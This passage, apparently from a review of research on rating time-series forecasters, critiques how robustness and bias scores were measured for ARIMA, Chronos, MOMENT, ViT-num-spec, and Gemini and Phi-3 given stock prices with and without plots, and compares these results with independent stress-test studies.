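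A zero price for Meta is also easy to catch. In 2025 Lakkaraju and colleagues deleted every 80th price instead of setting it to zero, and ARIMA's MASE stayed at 3.79. The 2014 version scored 5.30 with the zeros left in. A bank that turned impossible zeros into blanks before forecasting with ARIMA would therefore lose no accuracy. Halved prices are harder to filter because a real stock can lose half its value in a day, though a price that halves and then doubles the next morning is suspicious.

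Another simple baseline is to repeat the last known price, as Zeng and colleagues did in 2023. An altered price would affect this forecast only if it fell on the last of the 80 input days, which happens in one window out of 80. Suppose the baseline scored 3.7 on undamaged data and the stocks moved by 1.2 percent on a typical day. A forecast of zero would miss by about 83 typical daily moves, which would add about 1 to the average over all windows. By this rough estimate, the baseline would score 4.7 under drop-to-zero and 4.2 under value halved. The 2014 version scored 5.30 and 4.24, so it may be no more robust than repeating the last price.

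### Whether the image helps

ARIMA is a statistical formula fitted to one series, while ViT-num-spec is a neural network that was trained on thousands of series and also uses an image. When ViT-num-spec handles a zero better than ARIMA, any of these differences could be the reason. The scaling of its input and output may also matter, because a network trained to produce values between 0 and 1 is unlikely to forecast a price of minus 5,000 dollars.

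Training data alone makes a large difference. The 2014 and pandemic versions share a design and both use images, but they scored 5.30 and 11.18 under drop-to-zero. Chronos, a time-series foundation model that takes only numbers, scored 5.40 under drop-to-zero and 4.99 under value halved in the 2025 study. It was close to the 2014 version under drop-to-zero and much better than the pandemic version on both tests. Chronos got 29 percent worse under drop-to-zero than on undamaged data, and the 2014 version got 44 percent worse, so a forecaster evidently doesn't need images to withstand drop-to-zero.

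The right comparison for ViT-num-spec would have been the stripe-only network from 2023, trained on the same years and given the same damaged prices, because any difference would have come from the spectrogram. The 2025 study compares the same models with and without images, but it uses general-purpose language models and a line chart rather than ViT-num-spec and a spectrogram.

### Dollars and industries

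MASE and SMAPE adjust for the size of the prices, but WRS, APE and PIE % do not, because they use residuals in dollars. ARIMA's APE of 61.87 under drop-to-zero, with industry as the confounder, is a dollar amount. A model with the same percentage error on every stock would look biased against companies with higher stock prices.

The distinction matters because investors decide how much money to invest, and the share price determines how many shares they get. Someone with 6,000 dollars can buy 15 shares at 400 dollars or 200 shares at 30 dollars. A 5 percent error is worth 300 dollars either way. The model's error therefore affects that investor equally for both companies, even though a t-test on the residuals would almost certainly find a difference.

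Lakkaraju and colleagues treat price range as part of what company and industry represent. They argue that investors would want to know whether a model makes larger errors on Meta than on Merck because of their price ranges. That is a fair question, but a high score then shows that errors grow with the share price, which is true of almost any forecaster. Calling this industry bias suggests that the model handles banks differently from drug companies, which the score can't show.

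They also compare companies within each industry, partly to limit the effect of volatility. This doesn't remove the price problem, because share prices differ widely in two of the three pairs. Meta traded at roughly 200 to 500 dollars during the test and Google at roughly 100 to 160. Merck's shares cost about three or four times as much as Pfizer's. Only Wells Fargo and Citigroup had similar prices, both mostly between 35 and 65 dollars. A significant difference between those two banks would be much better evidence of company bias than the combined score.

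APE has a related problem. In an average of dollar residuals, a given percentage error on Meta counts about ten times as much as the same error on Pfizer, so a model's robustness score depends heavily on how it handles Meta. Dividing each residual by the last undamaged input price, *x* with subscript *t*, would fix both problems:

$$R_t^{\text{rel}} = \max_{1 \le i \le 20} \frac{\hat{x}_{t+i} - x_{t+i}}{x_t}$$

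The raters could then run the rest of the method unchanged. Any remaining industry differences would be worth explaining, though some might still reflect how much the stocks move from day to day.

### Developers among the raters

Two of this study's seven authors, Zhen Zeng and Rachneet Kaur, had helped build the model under test, although the ratings are meant to come from outsiders. The group's *Funding* page also lists a JPMorgan Chase research award for 2023 and 2024, recorded as a gift, for work on trust certificates for AI systems in finance.

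There is a practical case for involving developers. They know how to run the model properly, and outsiders would have struggled to obtain two versions trained on different years. The authors also published poor results, including the pandemic version's 11.18, the 2014 version's 8.26 without its price stripe, and ARIMA's lead in sign accuracy.

But the ratings are relative, so they depend heavily on who chooses the methods to compare. Zeng and Kaur had already built the stripe-only network and found that it almost tied with the full model on stocks, and that repeating the last price came within 1 percent of the full model. The 2024 comparison leaves out both methods, although they were the most likely to weaken its main result. There may be an innocent reason, such as limited time, but an independent rater would have had strong reason to include them. The study is better described as a developer's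 test that uses a rater's method than as an outside assessment.

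## Rating language models and foundation models as stock forecasters

In February 2025, Lakkaraju and colleagues published the group's first causal ratings of language models. They asked Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Phi-3 to continue a list of stock prices, and compared the results with those of two foundation models built for time series. They concluded that models do better when also given a plot of the prices, and that pre-training on time series helps. The figures in their appendix only weakly support both conclusions.

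### The models and the prompt

They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash and Phi-3-vision in two setups each, one with only numbers and one with a line plot added. The two time-series models, Amazon's Chronos and Carnegie Mellon's MOMENT, take only numbers. They used all four models without further training. The models date from the first half of 2024 and newer ones have replaced them, so the ratings do not apply to current products. ARIMA and the biased and random baselines bring the total to nine systems.

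The prompt for Gemini and Phi-3 contains an instruction to act as a forecasting model, the 80 prices, and a request for the next 20 values without any discussion, so the models couldn't work through the problem in writing before they answered. The prompt doesn't mention stocks or name a company.

The published plotting code names the company in each plot's title, which reads "Time Series for" followed by the company label. The test prices end in April 2024, and Google released Gemini 1.5 Flash in May 2024, so the model's training data may include some of those prices. If a plot improves a forecast, the company name in the title could be the cause.

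The stocks and two of the perturbations, drop-to-zero and value halved, come from the 2024 test. The new perturbation, **missing values**, deletes every 80th price. The experimenters apply all three to the plots as well as the numbers.

### The averages

Lower is better in every column except the last.

| System | APE | PIE % | WRS | SMAPE | MASE | Sign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, numbers | 8.34 | 622 | 5.05 | 0.06 | 5.04 | 50.93% |
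| Gemini, numbers and plot | 6.49 | 523 | 5.21 | 0.07 | 6.75 | 52.94% |
| Phi-3, numbers | 28.53 | 2,678 | 6.28 | 0.10 | 9.03 | 44.42% |
| Phi-3, numbers and plot | 21.94 | 1,656 | 5.38 | 0.09 | 7.91 | 47.40% |
| MOMENT | 17.46 | 1,466 | 5.75 | 0.10 | 9.13 | 40.91% |
| Chronos | 8.42 | 742 | 5.46 | 0.05 | 4.67 | 51.99% |
| ARIMA | 28.28 | 1,206 | 3.96 | 0.06 | 8.54 | 58.57% |
| Random baseline | 29.65 | 2,734 | 5.34 | 0.83 | 86.74 | 49.71% |
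| Biased baseline | 50.37 | 5,198 | 6.90 | 1.28 | 947.56 | 62.60% |

Gemini with plots has the lowest APE and PIE %, and Chronos has the lowest SMAPE and MASE. ARIMA has the lowest WRS and the best sign accuracy of the serious forecasters. Chronos beats ARIMA on average MASE only because of the data with zeros and halved prices. ARIMA has the lower MASE on undamaged data (3.79 against 4.18) and on data with missing values (3.79 against 4.10).

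ARIMA's low WRS is partly a side effect of its largest errors. Its industry WRS is 5.9 on undamaged data and falls to 2.6 under drop-to-zero, where a few of its errors are enormous. A t-test compares the gap between two averages with the spread of the errors, so a few enormous errors can hide a real difference between industries by widening that spread.

### How much of the APE is noise

The missing-values test is a useful check on APE because it barely affects some models. Deleting prices leaves ARIMA's accuracy unchanged, yet its APE is 7.87 dollars when the raters match on industry and 7.42 when they match on company. The random baseline ignores its input, so its true APE is zero, but the published values range from 15 to 49. Keeping the largest APE from several samples exaggerates such chance differences.

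With that much noise, the gaps between Gemini with plots (6.49), Gemini without them (8.34) and Chronos (8.42) mean very little. Phi-3's poor rating is also doubtful. With numbers only, it has the highest APE of any real model, but damaging the data hardly worsens its forecasts, which are bad throughout (MASE between 8.68 and 9.32).

Noise may also explain why Lakkaraju and colleagues contradict themselves on whether company or industry is the stronger confounder. They report more confounding from company in one passage, but more from industry in another passage and the appendix. For APE, they name industry in the main text and company in the appendix. Averaging the appendix's raw scores over the six foundation-model versions and ARIMA gives a PIE % of 1,250 for industry and 1,291 for company, and APEs of 17.1 and 17.0 respectively. Neither confounder is clearly stronger, and the gap is large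 only if the averages include the two artificial baselines.

### Whether the plot helps

The abstract credits the multimodal versions with better robustness and better accuracy. In the conclusion, Lakkaraju and colleagues write that the single-mode models were more accurate. The MASE figures show that the effect on accuracy depends on the model:

| | Undamaged | Drop-to-zero | Value halved | Missing values |
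|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, numbers | 4.64 | 6.13 | 4.74 | 4.64 |
| Gemini, numbers and plot | 10.37 | 5.65 | 5.59 | 5.39 |
| Phi-3, numbers | 8.91 | 9.19 | 9.32 | 8.68 |
| Phi-3, numbers and plot | 7.19 | 8.87 | 8.49 | 7.11 |

The plot helps Phi-3 in all four conditions, but Phi-3 with the plot still does worse than Gemini with numbers alone. The plot helps Gemini only under drop-to-zero.

Gemini's error of 10.37 with plots on intact data is almost twice its error with a price missing, and deleting information shouldn't improve a forecast that much. A fault in the intact-data run, such as misread output, seems a more likely explanation. The accuracy claim is still unsupported without that run, because Gemini's average error over the three damaged conditions is 5.54 with the plot and 5.17 without it.

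The suspect run also affects the robustness claim, since APE compares damaged runs with the undamaged one. Gemini's average error nearly halves from the undamaged run to the damaged ones, yet its APE is the lowest of all. The signed residual could explain this if the bad forecasts were mostly too low. The undamaged run should be repeated before anyone relies on Gemini's rating.

Other studies comparing plots with numbers give mixed results. In *A systematic evaluation of vision-language models for observational astronomical reasoning tasks* (2026), Gemini, GPT-5.2 and Claude all handled measurements over time better as tables than as plots. Claude's accuracy rose from 30 percent with plots to 53 percent with tables. In *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026), four older models answered questions about heart recordings slightly better from plots, probably because the lists of numbers were very long,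 unlike a list of 80 prices.

*CaTS-Bench* (2025) has a design closer to the group's. It removed the plot and kept the numbers, and most models' descriptions of the series barely changed. Plots did help in *MLLM4TS* (2025), but that model was designed to combine them with numbers, which is a much stronger intervention than adding an image to a prompt.

*Semantics or Structure?* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, shows how easily researchers can credit the wrong input. It examined three forecasting models that read text alongside numbers. The researchers removed the text or replaced it with a fixed phrase, text from another date, text on another subject, or a sentence listing the true future values. None of these changes altered the average error by more than 0.5 percent.

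Two of the models had nevertheless seemed to benefit from text, because switching the text off raised their errors by 1.9 and 7.5 percent. Sridhar and colleagues found that the same switch also removed a column containing a simple forecast based on past values. Removing that column alone accounted for most of the increase in error in one model, and the column made up half of the final forecast in the other.

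The audit covered one benchmark and didn't test images, but the same kind of control would suit Gemini. The experimenters could keep the 80 prices and swap in another stock's plot, then repeat the test with the right plot and no title. If Gemini forecast as well with the wrong plot as with the right one, it wouldn't be using the plot.

### Whether time-series pre-training helps

The evidence for pre-training on time series comes from Chronos, which has a MASE of 4.67. MOMENT was also pre-trained on time series, but its MASE of 9.13 is the worst of the six foundation-model versions. Chronos and MOMENT average 6.90, against 7.18 for the four versions of Gemini and Phi-3, a much smaller gap than the one between Chronos and MOMENT themselves. Gemini with numbers only scores 5.04, close to Chronos, and has about the same APE.

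MOMENT may not have had a fair test. The published settings freeze the whole model except its final forecasting layer, as developers normally do before training that layer on new data. But Lakkaraju and colleagues say they ran all the models without such training. If nobody trained the layer, readers can learn little about MOMENT's pre-training from its results.

*How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* reports that a model's skill without further training depends heavily on the domains in its pre-training data. A comparison of two time-series models with two general ones can't separate the effect of that data from the effects of model size or design. The group's finding that "decoder-only" designs do best has a similar weakness, because Gemini is the only model in that category.

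### The user study

Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested whether their method's output helps people compare models. Over two weeks, they recruited 26 participants from universities and industry. Each participant looked at graphs of the residuals of six systems and an ideal one, with the mean and standard deviation of the errors, and ranked the systems. The participants scored the difficulty of this task from 1 (hardest) to 5. They then saw the method's ranking, scored its accuracy, and scored how hard it was to compare the systems with its help.

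The participants saw rankings of the systems from best to worst, not ratings of 1, 2 or 3, so the study didn't test the format that the group proposes to publish.

| Comparison | Ease with graphs | Ease with ranking | p-value | Perceived accuracy of ranking | Agreement with users' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, drop-to-zero | 2.69 | 3.23 | 0.030 | 2.92 | 0.91 |
| Robustness, value halved | 2.65 | 3.08 | 0.059 | 2.81 | 0.14 |
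| Fairness | 2.54 | 2.92 | 0.12 | 2.77 | 0.73 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing at least this much improvement if the rankings made no difference. Lakkaraju and colleagues set their threshold at 0.1, so both robustness comparisons pass and fairness fails. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only drop-to-zero passes. The tests are one-sided, and two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values. The main text treats the fairness result as a failure, but the appendix presents it as a success at 85 percent confidence.

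Another problem is that all participants worked through the graphs first, so the second comparison may have felt easier because they already knew the systems. A control group that saw the graphs twice would have shown how much of that ease came from practice.

A ranking can also be easy to use but wrong. The last column gives the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. For halved prices, the method's ranking was almost unrelated to the participants' own, but they still found comparison easier with it. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest that people notice a halved price less readily than a price of zero.

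Even the 0.91 shows only that people and the method rank the systems similarly when both use the same residuals, not that either would choose the best model for new data. Participants scored the rankings' accuracy just below the midpoint of 3 in all three comparisons. An objective test would have participants choose a model, then measure its errors on prices that neither they nor the raters had seen.

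### Ratings joined to explanations

In *On Identifying Why and When Foundation Models Perform Well on Time-Series Forecasting* (2025), Widener, Lakkaraju and colleagues combined ratings with automated explanations of forecasts. They tested ARIMA, a newer version of Chronos, Meta's Llama 3.1 (with and without fine-tuning), and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and uses hand-designed features such as moving averages. The data covered the same six stocks, one building's power use, pedestrian counts in Melbourne, and sales of 2,674 car parts.

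Gradient boosting had the lowest MASE in all four domains. Widener and colleagues conclude that foundation models excel only in stable or trending domains such as finance, but even that depends on the measure:

| Stock forecasts | MASE | SMAPE | Effect of company on error | WRS between months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 4.32 | 10.3% | 28.76 | 0.85 |
| Chronos | 5.48 | 5.3% | 13.64 | 0.66 |
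| ARIMA | 7.69 | 5.9% | 18.19 | 0.75 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 8.92 | 8.6% | 20.20 | 0.85 |
| Llama, not fine-tuned | 88.06 | 169.0% | 106.02 | 0.27 |

The ratings in this study show whether a model's errors on undamaged inputs vary from company to company or month to month. Llama without fine-tuning gets the best rating for consistency across months, although its SMAPE is close to the maximum of 200 percent. Its errors are about equally large in every month, so a buyer would have to read the rating alongside the accuracy figures.

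Widener and colleagues explained the forecasts with SHAP, which divides a forecast among the inputs according to how much each contributed, and a version of LIME, which alters stretches of the input to see how the forecast changes. ARIMA depended mostly on the latest prices, while Chronos also used earlier ones. The LIME results changed when the researchers cut the series into 10 stretches instead of 20, and they advise treating these results as exploratory.

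The SHAP explanations come from a simpler model trained to imitate Chronos, and the imitation is questionable. On pedestrian counts, the simpler model's error (MASE) is 0.71, while Chronos's is 1.47. A faithful copy would repeat Chronos's mistakes, so the explanations may describe the copy better than they describe Chronos.

### Independent tests of robustness

Foundation models look much worse in the broadest outside test. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 forecasters on six energy and weather datasets, with no financial data. It ran each model on the same stretch of data with and without a fault, which made matching unnecessary, and compared both forecasts with the values that actually followed.

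They used four kinds of fault. The first is a brief shock to a single series, with its timing distorted. The second breaks the usual relationship between series that move together. In the third, a series shifts to a new trend and rhythm while data go missing around the change. In the fourth, a faulty sensor's error spreads to other series.

The shocks and broken relationships raised no model's median error by more than 18 percent. The other two faults raised errors far more. For example, Chronos's median error rose by 3 percent after a shock and by about 69,000 percent after a shift with missing data.

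Zhao and colleagues conclude that foundation models are the most accurate on clean data and the most fragile, but their table gives some reason for caution. On clean data, Google's TimesFM came second of 21 by mean squared error, while two other foundation models, Chronos and Moirai, came 11th and 13th. The three took the last three places when ranked by the ratio of average error on faulty data to average error on clean data. By median increase in error, which extreme cases affect less, TimesFM came 18th, Chronos 17th and Moirai 10th.

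The shift test also penalises models for following recent data. The fault changes the recent values but not the true future ones, so a model that continues the new trend is bound to be wrong. This penalty is fair if a sensor has failed, but not if a stock has really moved to a new level, because the model is then right to follow it. Even repeating the last value did very badly on this test, with a median increase of about 27,000 percent.

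The zeros and halved prices in the group's tests most resemble the brief shocks, which the foundation models handled well. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, especially since the group compared Chronos mainly with prompted language models, while Zhao and colleagues compared it with many models trained on the test domains. But a good rating for isolated errors is not evidence that a model will cope with a lasting change in the data.

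Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026) argue in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* that simple changes to individual values miss the failures that matter most. In the Texas winter storm of 2021, record heating demand, generator failures and sensor outages happened at the same time. A financial equivalent would be a crash that changes how stocks move relative to one another. Srivastava's group has its models forecast each stock separately, so its tests can't include such a crash.

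In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied deliberate attacks by searching for the small input changes that would do the most harm. Srivastava's group instead alters prices at fixed intervals.

Independent tests have a weakness too, because foundation models may have trained on the test data. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) cites a count in which only about 6 percent of the 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 such models were absent from every model's training data. The group's stock prices are less exposed to this problem, at least for Chronos, because they postdate its training data.

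*Foundation or Formula?* avoids the problem by using simulated series. Of the five foundation models it covers, only the new TimesFM-3 kept its worst-case error relative to classical methods within bounds, and it did so only for monthly forecasts up to two years ahead.
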